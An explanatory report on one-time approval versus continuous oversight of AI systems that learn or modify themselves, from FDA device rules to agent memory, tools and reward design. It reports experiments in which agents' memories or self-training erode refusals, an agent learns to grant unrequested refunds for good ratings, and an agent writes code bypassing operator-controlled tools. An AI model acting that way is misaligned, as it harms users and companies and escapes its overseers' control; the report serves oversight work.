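# One-time approval and continuous oversight of AI systems that learn or modify themselves

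## Approval, monitoring and AI systems that change after release

An AI system can change after its maker has tested it. The maker may issue a new version, the system may learn from the cases it handles, or it may rewrite part of itself. Whoever is responsible for the system (a regulator, a hospital, the company that built it) then has to work out how much of the pre-release evidence still applies and what to check from then on.

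One-time approval is a decision, based on evidence from before release, to allow the use of a particular version of a system. Continuous oversight consists of repeated or standing checks on a system in use, by people with the power to restrict, correct or withdraw it. A regime can use both, and medical device makers are used to submitting evidence before they sell a device and monitoring it once it is on the market. Dividing the work between approval and continuous oversight is hard when the system under review changes.

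Medical regulators have worked on that problem longest. In April 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D.*, which gives the example of a program that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and marks the places where it detects signs of cancer.

### Models, weights and agents

The core of the scan reader is a model. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) works to harmonise device oversight across countries. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) defines a model as a mathematical construct that produces an inference or prediction from new data, and that results from a training algorithm learning from earlier data. For images, the model is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns the pixels' brightness values into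 a score for each region of the image. The numbers the network multiplies by and adds along the way are its weights, or parameters. A large network has millions or billions of them.

Training sets the weights. The developer collects mammograms with known answers, say from biopsies, and the network scores each one. A loss function measures how far the scores fall from the answers. For every weight *w*, the training algorithm works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the loss *L*, and moves the weight a small step that way:

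new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate *η* sets the size of each step. After many steps, the scores come close to the right answers on the training images.

Good scores on images a model has already seen are weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones, so developers hold some images back. *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered* (Carolan, McGonigle and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual division of the data: developers fit the model's parameters on a training set, fine-tune the model on a validation set, and use an independent test set to get an unbiased evaluation of the final model. The test results are for one particular set of weights. Even a few more training steps produce, strictly speaking, a different model, though perhaps one that behaves almost identically.

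A hospital buys a device that contains a model, and IMDRF distinguishes between the two. In its example, a maker could use the same model to build a thermometer that reports degrees, one that reports "subnormal", "normal" or "fever", or one that reports only whether there is a fever. In the scan reader, a threshold turns scores into marks. If the maker lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4, the program will tend to catch more cancers and raise more false alarms, even though the model's weights stay the same.

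*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out through a series of actions. A language model (a model that has learned from text to produce text) chooses each action as the work goes along, using written instructions and a record of what the agent has done so far. The model can call tools, which are functions that query a database, fetch a web page, run code or send an email. A long-term memory carries information from one task to the next. Many agents also have guardrails, which are checks that the developer tells the agent to apply to its own behaviour. Two runs of the same task may take different routes, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen routes ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

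Suppose a hospital builds such an agent around the scan reader. The agent fetches the patient's earlier mammograms, calls the reader as one of its tools, drafts a report, sends it to the radiologist and keeps notes on how each radiologist likes reports laid out. Changing the agent's instructions, notes or tools can change what the radiologist sees without changing any model's weights.

### Approving a version and approving an action

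One-time approval of the scan reader covers a single version, with specific weights, a specific threshold and a specific intended use. Under continuous oversight, the hospital could log every mark, compare the marks with later diagnoses and count how often radiologists overrule them, while the maker would be prepared to retrain the model or restore an earlier version (a rollback). Counting the overrulings is useful because, as IMDRF points out, they may become frequent even when technical monitoring shows the model performing as expected.

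In another sense of "approval", an agent proposes an action, such as emailing a patient about a follow-up scan, and waits until a person agrees. According to Kaptein and colleagues, this settles whether one specific action is acceptable when the agent proposes it, but not whether the steps that led to it were acceptable. For example, reading a database is harmless by itself, but reading it and then sending an external email may leak confidential data, and nobody who inspects either step alone will notice. They also doubt that a reviewer contributes much when given a large amount of context and little time.

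In the hospital, approving the email does not tell the clerk which version of the scan-reading AI scored the scan, or whether anyone has tested that version. Even a thousand such approvals a day are not continuous oversight of the system unless someone collects the refusals, looks for a pattern and can take the system out of use. Likewise, a regulator who approves the AI has not approved any particular mark on a patient's scan.

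### Four kinds of system

IMDRF sorts models into those with no planned updates, those that receive updates in discrete steps, and those that implement updates on their own. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or tools fits poorly into this scheme because its model may not change at all. A clearer scheme has four kinds of system: locked systems, systems that their makers update in versions, systems that learn in use, and systems that modify themselves.

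FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, gives the usual definition of a "locked" algorithm, which is one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. If a regulator approves the scan reader in this form, the approval certifies that one fixed function reached a certain sensitivity (the share of cancers it marks) and specificity (the share of healthy scans it leaves unmarked) on certain test cases. Five years later the program will still mark those scans in the same way, but its accuracy in a hospital can decline if the hospital has bought new scanners or begun to serve an older population. This is one form of drift. The approval still describes the product correctly, but it may no longer describe the product's performance in that hospital.

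A model can meet one half of the FDA's definition of "locked" without meeting the other. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model with fixed parameters may answer the same question differently on two occasions. IMDRF notes that this variation does not necessarily indicate better or worse performance. For these models, "locked" can sensibly mean only that the parameters do not change with use.

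Most locked products still change occasionally because their makers update them. Gottlieb described how the manufacturer periodically trains the algorithm on new data, then verifies and validates the result by hand. Each version stays locked until the next release. The scan reader's approval certifies version 1, so once the hospital installs version 2, the test figures no longer describe the program it runs. Whether the permission carries over is a separate legal question. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* covers one such update to Fibresolve, a product for diagnosing the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Along with the original device, the FDA had accepted a change control plan, which sets out changes that need no new review. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the old one. Outside suppliers can also change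 a product. IMDRF lists the risk that a device gets worse because a supplier has altered a general-purpose model inside it.

A system that learns in use needs no such release by hand. The FDA divides the process into two stages. The algorithm first learns how to change its behaviour, for instance from newly added cases, and an update then puts the new version into service. The same input may therefore give different outputs before and after the update. Suppose the scan reader gives a faint shadow a score of 0.48, just under its threshold of 0.5, and leaves it unmarked. After it learns from a month of radiologists' corrections, the same shadow on the same image scores 0.53 and gets a mark. Two hospitals that install the same product in January may have different versions of it by June. These changes may well be improvements, but the regulator certified the original weights (and the learning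 process, if it examined that), so the approval no longer describes the weights in use after the first update.

Carolan and colleagues distinguish continuous learning from ordinary self-calibration, such as a device adjusting to room temperature, because continuous learning changes parts of the trained network itself, without controlled version releases. The boundary between continuous learning and versioned updates is not sharp. The FDA described a spectrum from locked to continuously learning, and a system that its maker retrains every night by an automatic procedure falls somewhere in the middle. A practical test is whether anyone examines each change before it reaches a patient.

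In the fourth kind, the system itself changes its instructions, memory, tools, code or weights. In continual learning, the designers normally fix the update rule beforehand and only the data vary, whereas a self-modifying agent may influence what changes. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own helper function for sending email and so bypasses the email tool that its operators control. They call this an emerging concern because most agents in companies cannot run code without restrictions.

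In a less dramatic case, the agent around the scan reader might store a note to leave faint calcifications out of a radiologist's summaries after that radiologist has dismissed several. The reader's weights would still be the approved ones, and rerunning the original test would give the same figures, but fewer findings would reach the radiologist. An approval of the whole agent would have covered its starting state, so it would be out of date once the agent saved the note. A change to weights goes deeper. Tallam (2026) writes in *Layered Mutability* that editing an agent's description of itself alters the instruction, while editing its weights alters the interpreter of the instruction.

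For all four kinds, an overseer can examine the system's objective, its outputs or its learning process. The objective is what the designers train or instruct the system to optimise, such as agreement with biopsy results, though the system may learn a different aim. Outputs are what the system does in a given case, such as the marks it puts on a scan, and an outsider can measure them without knowing how the program works. The learning process is the data, feedback and update rule by which the system changes. A locked scan reader has finished learning by the time it is approved, but one that learns from radiologists' corrections is still changing, and it may be learning from careless corrections even if the marks it puts on scans today are excellent. IMDRF therefore recommends tracking the learning mechanism as well as performance for devices that adapt.

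### How the problem arose in medicine

The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995, and for more than two decades the rules for ordinary devices seemed adequate. A maker submitted evidence before first selling a product and again if it made an important change. On the 510(k) route, the maker shows that a device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Under FDA guidance, a change to software on this route might require a new submission if it created or altered a risk of significant harm, changed the controls against such harm, or significantly affected clinical function or performance.

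These rules suit a product that changes rarely. But retraining is usually meant to change a model's performance, so a more effective update is more likely to need review. The FDA expected that many modifications to AI software would involve retraining or a new architecture, and that under its guidance they would need another review before release.

The matter became pressing in 2018, when the agency authorised IDx-DR, which screens for the eye disease diabetic retinopathy, and a second product that alerts doctors to a possible stroke. The AI products it had authorised until then were generally locked. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) explained in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* why makers would probably leave them that way. A new review takes money and effort. Proposing an update also signals that the product already on sale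 has a deficiency, and the regulator may reject the replacement or take a long time to approve it.

The FDA published its discussion paper on 2 April 2019, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2019). The agency acknowledged that the traditional way of regulating devices "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies". It proposed overseeing products throughout their lives and letting makers submit plans for future changes at the first review. The paper was a request for comment, a step short of draft guidance, and the FDA warned that it might need new powers from Congress to carry out the scheme in full. That December, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* that a regulator can either limit marketing to the version it reviewed or permit an algorithm that keeps adapting. They thought the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms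 missed the main risks, several of which come from changes in a model's surroundings.

Medical devices that learn in use nevertheless remain rare. More than 1,500 AI-enabled devices had FDA authorisation by June 2026, but Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that devices on the market are still generally locked. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, describe a 2022 Chinese guideline that requires developers to lock a self-learning algorithm once it is on sale and bars automatic updates without a fresh approval. Medicine therefore has much more experience with locked products and versioned updates than with products that learn from their own patients.

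## Find out which parts of the system can change

Only a few things can change after a locked scan reader is approved: its version, its threshold, and the scanners and patients it is used with. Many more can change in the agent built around the reader, and the agent can change some of them itself. An overseer who approves the agent without listing what can change does not really know what the approval covers.

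For each part, the overseer also needs to know who or what changes it, how fast it changes, and how visible and reversible the changes are. The answers can differ widely between parts of the same agent.

### Five layers and a score

Tallam divides an agent into five layers. Pretraining gives the model its basic weights and most of its abilities. Post-training alignment then shapes its habits, including what it refuses to do. The self-narrative is a file describing the agent's role and character, which the agent reads at every interaction and can sometimes edit. The fourth layer is memory. The fifth is weight-level adaptation, which is any further training that draws on the agent's own activity.

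Each layer gets four numbers between 0 and 1. The mutation rate *μ* is how often the layer changes, and the coupling *c* is how strongly it affects behaviour. Reversibility *r* and observability *o* are how easily people can undo a change and how well they can see it. Tallam combines them into a governance load *g*:

*g* = *μ* × *c* × (1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05)

The 0.05 keeps the score finite when a layer is almost invisible.

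| Layer | *μ* | *c* | *r* | *o* | Load *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight-level adaptation | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Memory scores (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65) / 0.60 ≈ 0.61, and weights score (0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90) / 0.20 = 0.90. Weights score higher even though they change less often, mainly because people can see little of the change. The self-narrative changes most often but scores only 0.02, because anyone can read the file and restore the old version.

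Tallam chose the inputs to illustrate the formula and did not measure them, so the ranking deserves little trust. If memory's observability were 0.30 instead of 0.55, its score would rise to 1.04 and exceed the score for weights. The formula is more useful as a form to fill in, because the overseer has to assign a number to each property and defend it. It also shows where an operator can reduce the load. If the operator freezes the weights, *μ* is 0 and so is the load.

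Tallam concludes from the scheme that reviewers should review an agent at the pace of the deepest layer that is changing. Checking the instruction file once a month reveals little about an agent whose memory changes every day.

### Restoring the instructions and keeping the memory

The self-narrative gets a low score on the assumption that restoring the file undoes the change. Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent's original self-description called for care and openness about uncertainty, while an edited version called for concise, decisive answers. With the edited version in place, simulated users repeatedly asked for fast, confident answers, and the agent decided what to remember. Tallam then restored the original description and left the memory unchanged.

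In each of four conditions, the agent gave advice on five awkward decisions, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete data or how to handle an odd payment request. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Strength of edited style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
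| Original description, no memory | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The score for the edited style had risen from 2.0 to 7.0, and it fell back to 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the shift therefore remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). Anyone who inspected the file would have found the approved text, but the agent no longer behaved as the text described.

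This experiment was small, with five tasks, one model family and a judge from that same family. It was also confounded, because one of the simulated users asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, and the agent may have still been following that stored request. No condition paired the original description with memories from the same users, so the experiment cannot show that the edit itself had a lasting effect. For an overseer, the practical result is the same either way, because restoring the file did not restore the behaviour.

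Tallam then ran a pilot with ten tasks and two small models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A program, rather than a judge, measured how far each answer lay in meaning from the answer in the control condition. After the restoration, the distance averaged 78% of its earlier value for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But editing the description without adding any memory moved the answers about as far as the restored condition did (0.153 against 0.149 for GPT-4o-mini). The remaining distance may come from the added memory, or any change to the text in front of a question may shift the answer by that much. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate the two explanations.

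If the 0.68 is even roughly right, the 0.95 for the self-narrative's reversibility applies to the file, not to its effects. Replacing it with 0.32 raises that layer's load from 0.02 to 0.32. An inventory should therefore specify whether each reversibility score is for the layer itself or for its effects.

### Experiments on four kinds of change

Tallam's scheme has no layer for tools or for workflow, which is the order in which an agent or team of agents carries out its steps. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested both, along with self-training and memory. They use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself cause unintended harm.

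In self-training, a model produces its own practice material and learns from it. In the Absolute-Zero method, for example, one model alternates between setting and solving coding tasks, and a program checks the answers. Every model tested became less safe after self-training, even when the practice material contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that SEAgent carried out unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers only slightly, from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

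The memory results matter more for oversight, because here the weights never change. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and save the strategies it had learned. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Before the memory built up, the agent refused 99.4% of them. Afterwards it refused 54.4%, a fall from 159 requests to 87. Attack success, the share of requests for which it produced the harmful result, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. (The remaining quarter counted as neither.)

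An agent can also learn the wrong objective from its memory. In the researchers' example, a customer-service agent keeps records of past cases and customer ratings. Refunds tend to go with high ratings, so the agent starts offering refunds nobody asked for. The researchers wrote 40 such test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback. In more than 60% of them, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback in ways that harmed the user or the company. Without the memory, no model did so in any case. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the 60% figure measures how models react to misleading histories, not how often such histories arise.

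One simulation ran an agent through 100 rounds of customer service and tested it every ten rounds. The agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. The logs show that shortly before the drop, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This is one simulation with ten test questions, but it suggests that a single incident can change an agent's behaviour too quickly for a quarterly review to catch.

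The team tried to fix this by telling agents to treat their memories as "for reference only". The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, and the attack success rate fell to 13.1%. In cases like the refund example, unsafe behaviour fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents two similar tasks in a row. An agent might write a tool that unpacks archive files, then reuse it on an archive rigged to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time. The researchers suggested scanning each new tool and checking it again at reuse, but did not test this. They also hid malicious code in popular software projects, and the most cautious model refused only 7.28% of them. When told to judge each project's safety first, it refused 69.0%.

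An automatic optimiser searched for 20 rounds for a better workflow for harmless coding problems, and produced one that generates three answers and combines them. With the new workflow, refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which is often the most harmful one when the request is malicious. A reviewer reading the new workflow would probably have approved it. Adding a safety instruction to the combining step reduced attack success only to 77.5%.

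### Results on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeats the memory and tool tests on 11 more recent models. With the misleading histories in memory, GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% unsafe in the service cases and from 40% to 100% in sales. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four fields. Each percentage rests on about ten cases, so small differences mean little, but GPT-5.2's increases were large. A warning in the prompt brought GPT-5.2 down to 0% in sales but made no difference in service.

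Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse with tools. It reused unsafe tools in 40% of cases and accepted 86% of the rigged software projects. A safety reminder cut the acceptance rate to about 3% but did not change the reuse rate. A good result for one part of an agent is therefore poor evidence about the other parts.

It may not hold for other kinds of memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven models collect experience from only harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven became more likely to comply. On one web test, attack success rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. To check that longer prompts were not the cause, the team replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates stayed within a few points of their starting values.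 They argue that an agent learns from records of finished tasks how to finish tasks, but not when to stop. Storing refusals as well limited the increase in compliance, but the agents then refused more harmless requests.

An inventory should also say whether an agent stores transcripts or its own summaries, not just that it has memory, because the form of the memory can affect how safely the agent acts. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), GPT-5.6 wrote notes after harmless sessions in which a user had asked it to put speed first. Those notes raised its rate of unsafe actions in all four comparisons, including from 0.18 to 0.30 and from 0.07 to 0.29. Full transcripts of the same sessions had almost no effect. Claude models wrote broader notes, stating a standing rule in 69% to 94% of their notes about permissions, compared with 15% for GPT-5.6.

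Many agents also save procedures, known as skills. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to create an automatic step that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard setup, and the agent leaks that person's files. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All of them saved unsafe skills, and 15 then caused harm in a new session of harmless tasks. When the earlier tasks were also harmless, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues did see damage from harmless experience, but they measured how agents responded to harmful requests afterwards, while Mao and colleagues measured harm during harmless tasks.

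*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking a change when the agent saves it and again when the agent uses it. Mao and colleagues tried this for skills on one agent. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a less strict version, harm was 5.3% and completion was 52.0%. Letting agents correct their own memories has had mixed results. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), Xie, Guo and colleagues planted misleading memories and counted how often models followed them. Qwen3-235B followed them in 76.9% of first-round questions, 49.1% with a safety prompt, and 20.4% with both the prompt and a tool for correcting memories. In tasks that involved other tools, the corresponding rates were 77.1%, 74.7% and 69.5%.

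There is one result in the other direction, from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Researchers ran agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some of them rewrote their own self-descriptions. The researchers then gave one of the rewritten files to four models and attacked them with instructions hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often than before, and for the weakest model the success rate fell from 53% to 33%. The agents may have become more cautious because Moltbook had an unusual amount of discussion about security, the subject of 34 of its 100 most popular posts. Self-modification evidently need not make an agent less safe, but its effect depends on what the agent encounters, which nobody can know at the time of approval.

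### Why rules for the model alone miss some of the change

Rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, focus on the model itself. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities before release and chooses safeguards based on the results. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI call this approach model-level governance. They think it is becoming less effective.

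A system's abilities depend on more than the data and computing power used in training, although model-level governance assumes that these matter most. A model can do more if it has longer to compute. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, has matched much larger ones by combining many of its own attempts. Tools can also add abilities. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Access to restricted data or equipment can add still more. These additions cost little compared with training a model, and others can copy them once somebody publishes the method, so a developer cannot try them all before release.

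Continual learning would make the problem worse. Goemans and colleagues treat it as a future concern because learning new tasks tends to erase a model's ability to do old ones, so most language models stay fixed. If models begin to learn continually, one that passed its tests could lose its safety training by accident, or a user could feed it data that corrupts it.

Their argument is about what a system can do, and the experiments on memory are about what it is willing to do. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) is relevant to both. It tested the same models inside different research agents, attacking them with harmful requests that a program kept rewording. GPT-5.5 refused 80% of the requests on its own but only 6% inside an agent called ChemToolAgent, where the attack success rate rose from 2% to 60%. Putting GPT-5.2 inside another agent, CACTUS, raised its refusal rate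 from 10% to 40%. The surrounding software can evidently make a model much more or much less likely to refuse, so a test of the model alone is a poor guide to how the product will behave.

One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do, since the most impressive agents run on the best models. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this and want other rules to supplement model-level governance, not replace it. But they answer that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability with the right additions. Critics can also say that the alternatives are impractical, because regulators cannot follow the thousands of companies that build on a model, and monitoring cloud computing raises privacy problems. The reply that preparation should start before model-level rules have failed does not really remove those obstacles. But the obstacles are much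 smaller for someone who oversees a single product, because its operator can find out what surrounds the model.

### An inventory for a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers emails, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to £100. The shop rents the language model from a supplier. An overseer does better to start by listing everything the agent can write to than by relying on the shop's own diagram, with its box marked "memory". On Moltbook, agents kept what they had learned in six forms, including log files and changes to their own Python code. The overseer then adds everything that other people can change.

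| Part | Who or what changes it | How fast | How visible | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The supplier, perhaps with help from an earlier model | Every few months, sometimes without notice | Low; the shop sees release notes and its own test results | Only while the supplier still offers the old version |
| Model settings, such as time to compute | The shop's engineers | Any day | High, in the configuration log | Fully |
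| Standing instructions | Shop staff, and the agent if it can write to the file | Weekly | High; anyone can compare versions | The file fully, the behaviour perhaps only in part |
| Case notes | The agent | After every conversation | Medium; the notes are readable but their effect is hard to predict | Poor without dated copies |
| Saved procedures | The agent | A few a week | Medium | Easy to delete, but notes may repeat them |
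| Scripts the agent writes | The agent | Now and then | High if the shop logs them, otherwise low | Easy to delete, though past actions stand |
| Order, refund and email tools | Engineers and outside suppliers | Monthly | Mixed | Depends on the supplier |
| Workflow, including when a person takes over | Engineers, or an optimiser if the shop uses one | Monthly, or overnight | High on paper, low in its effect on safety | Fully |
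| Refund policy and product pages | Other departments | Daily | High, if anyone thinks to look | Fully |
| Customer ratings | Customers | Constantly | High in total, low for a single case | The shop can discard them but not what the agent learned from them |
| Further training on the shop's cases | Nobody, while the function is off | Never | Very low once on | Needs a saved copy of the weights |

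The last row stays in the table even though the function it describes is turned off. If an engineer turns it on later, the overseer will have a record that the approval assumed it was off.

The overseer should also note which parts of the system provide input to others. Suppose a customer demands an unreasonable refund, gets it and leaves a five-star review. The agent writes a case note, and a week later it turns several such notes into a procedure for handling complaints. If the shop notices the extra refunds and restores last month's instructions, the notes and the procedure will still be there.

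Tallam's formula can help the shop decide where to focus its effort, as long as the shop treats the inputs as guesses. For the case notes, it might enter 0.9 for mutation rate, 0.8 for coupling, 0.3 for reversibility and 0.5 for observability, which gives a load of 0.92. Saving a dated copy of the notes every night, which any rollback would need, might raise reversibility to 0.8. A filter that shows staff every new note about refunds might raise observability to 0.75. With both changes, the load would be 0.18. The shop could also stop the agent from storing customer ratings beside its refund decisions, so the agent is less likely to learn that refunds earn five stars.

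## Choose whether to examine objectives, outputs or the learning process

An inventory lists the parts of a system that can change, but an overseer still has to decide what to examine when they do. Few overseers have the time or access to examine a system's objective, outputs and learning process thoroughly, and a system that looks fine on one check can look alarming on another.

### Reward and expected return

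Objectives are easiest to pin down in reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, *π*. As Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, the goal is to find the policy that collects the most reward over some period. The average of that total over chance events is the expected return *J*:

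*J*(*π*) = E[ Σ *γ*ᵗ × *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ], summed from *t* = 0 to *t* = *H*

The reward function *r* assigns a number to taking action *a* in situation *s*. The horizon *H* is the last step that counts. The discount factor *γ* is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. E stands for the average.

Suppose a company sells schools a program that teaches maths. In each session the program gives pupils either hard exercises or maths games, which are its outputs. The company rewards the program for minutes of use. That is the specified objective, and it doesn't include the improvement in maths that the schools are paying for. The program may learn a different aim. For example, if most sessions in training ended just after a wrong answer, it may have learned to avoid questions that pupils get wrong.

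The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these two gaps "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". In the first, the objective is an imperfect proxy for what people want, as minutes are for learning. In the second, the system has drawn the wrong general lesson from its training, as the tutor would if it learned to avoid difficult questions.

### A tutor that passes its output test

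Pupils spend 22 minutes on average in a session of hard exercises and 30 in a session of games. At release, 10% of sessions are games, so the average session lasts 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 30 = 22.8 minutes. An examiner who samples 200 sessions will find about 180 sets of exercises and 20 games. If all the exercises and games are correct and suitable for the pupils' age, the examiner will probably pass the program.

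Someone who examines the objective asks which policy would score highest. Every session that the program switches from exercises to games gains 8 minutes, so the highest-scoring policy serves only games. How quickly the program approaches that policy depends on its update rule. If each weekly update doubled the odds of a game, which start at 1 to 9, games would make up 31% of sessions after two weeks, 64% after four and 97% after eight.

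To make this prediction, the examiner needs the figures for how long exercises and games hold pupils, 22 and 30, as well as the phrase "minutes of use". If exercises held pupils for longer than games, the same objective would push the program towards exercises.

The discount factor also affects what the program learns. Suppose schools cancel after about 90 sessions if their pupils have learned nothing. With *γ* = 0.99 per session, a minute of use 90 sessions away counts for about 0.4 of a minute today, so the program might learn to keep giving pupils exercises. With *γ* = 0.9, it counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a minute, so the threat of cancellation has almost no effect.

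### The case for examining objectives

In the white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) give a similar example, a video app that learns to maximise watch time. They argue that the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, while those of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task. Review therefore has to start with the specification, before release.

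Their reason is feedback, which they explain with thermostats. A basic thermostat turns on the furnace when the room gets cold, but its rule stays the same. This is control feedback. A smart thermostat may also revise its rule based on how steady the temperature has been, which is behavioural feedback. If thousands of smart thermostats alter a town's demand for electricity, the system has changed its surroundings, which is exogenous feedback.

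A test at release covers control feedback and little else. The tutor's 200 sessions show how it reacts to pupils now, but not how it will revise its rule after a month of data, or whether teachers will start writing exercises that resemble games because the program serves those more often. This argument is hard to dispute for a system that learns in use. It is weaker for a locked system, although Gilbert and colleagues point out that a company can create the same kind of feedback by repeatedly retraining a model on fresh data from its users.

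They also consider the specification partly a matter of public policy. A self-driving car that plans only a moment ahead may brake hard at every stop sign, while one that plans miles ahead may drive very slowly to save fuel. Neither car is malfunctioning, and somebody has to decide which kind of driving other road users should accept.

### What a Reward Report contains

The same group proposed the Reward Report, a document for examiners that the developer would revise for as long as the system is in use. The researchers wrote one for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through user feedback. They worked from public documents and corresponded with the designers.

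| Section | What it asks for | Some of the BlenderBot 3 entries |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Owner, dates, contact | Meta AI; training began on 15 June 2022; no single contact for feedback |
| Optimisation intent | Goal, measures inside and outside the reward, known failures | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes; share of unsafe messages, as a measure for oversight only |
| Institutional interface | People affected, explanations, ways to complain | Users can see whether a message drew on memory or a web search; they can vote a message down but have no formal appeal |
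| Implementation | How the developer calculates the reward and uses data | Reward "based on minimizing safety risk"; no timetable for retraining; measurement details left blank |
| Evaluation | Tests, and how far to trust them | Paid testers held 15-message conversations, shorter than many real ones |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, and a log of changes | No public schedule; no specified trigger; no changes by January 2023 |

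The entries about the objective are inconsistent. One lists user votes among the performance measures, while another describes a reward based on safety. The report also gives three possible goals (keeping up a conversation, learning from feedback, or a sustainable mix of the two) and notes that Meta might later favour any of them. An examiner could not work out from these entries which policy would score highest, as one can for the tutor. The inconsistency may be there because outsiders wrote the report, but it may also describe the system accurately, since a commercial chatbot need not have a single settled objective.

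The report is more useful for judging the quality of the feedback. Users reacted positively to only about 4% of messages from the largest version of Meta's chatbot and marked 1.15% as off topic. If people vote only on unusually good or bad messages, the votes may greatly overstate how helpful the chatbot is. Meta planned to retrain it on those votes.

Gilbert and colleagues also wrote a report for an imaginary traffic system, which is closer to what an examiner needs. It gives a reward formula that favours a steady 25 metres per second and penalises gaps of less than a second between cars. It leaves some measures out of the reward, including the longest time any vehicle spends on the road section, so that overseers can use them as a check. In its log, the average reward is lower on the real road than in simulation, which prompts a review and an increase in the planning distance from 500 to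 800 metres.

The tutoring company could likewise keep test scores out of the reward and review the program if games exceeded 20% of sessions. If the odds of a game doubled every week, that limit would trigger a review after the second update.

### The case for examining outputs

Pupils suffer when a system gives them games in place of exercises, whatever objective the developer has documented, which is a reason to examine outputs. Output tests also require no access to the program's code. Drug regulators can similarly approve a medicine because trials show that it works, even if nobody fully understands how, as with lithium for bipolar disorder. But lithium does not alter its own chemistry in response to patients, so old trial results remain informative for longer than old tests of a system that learns.

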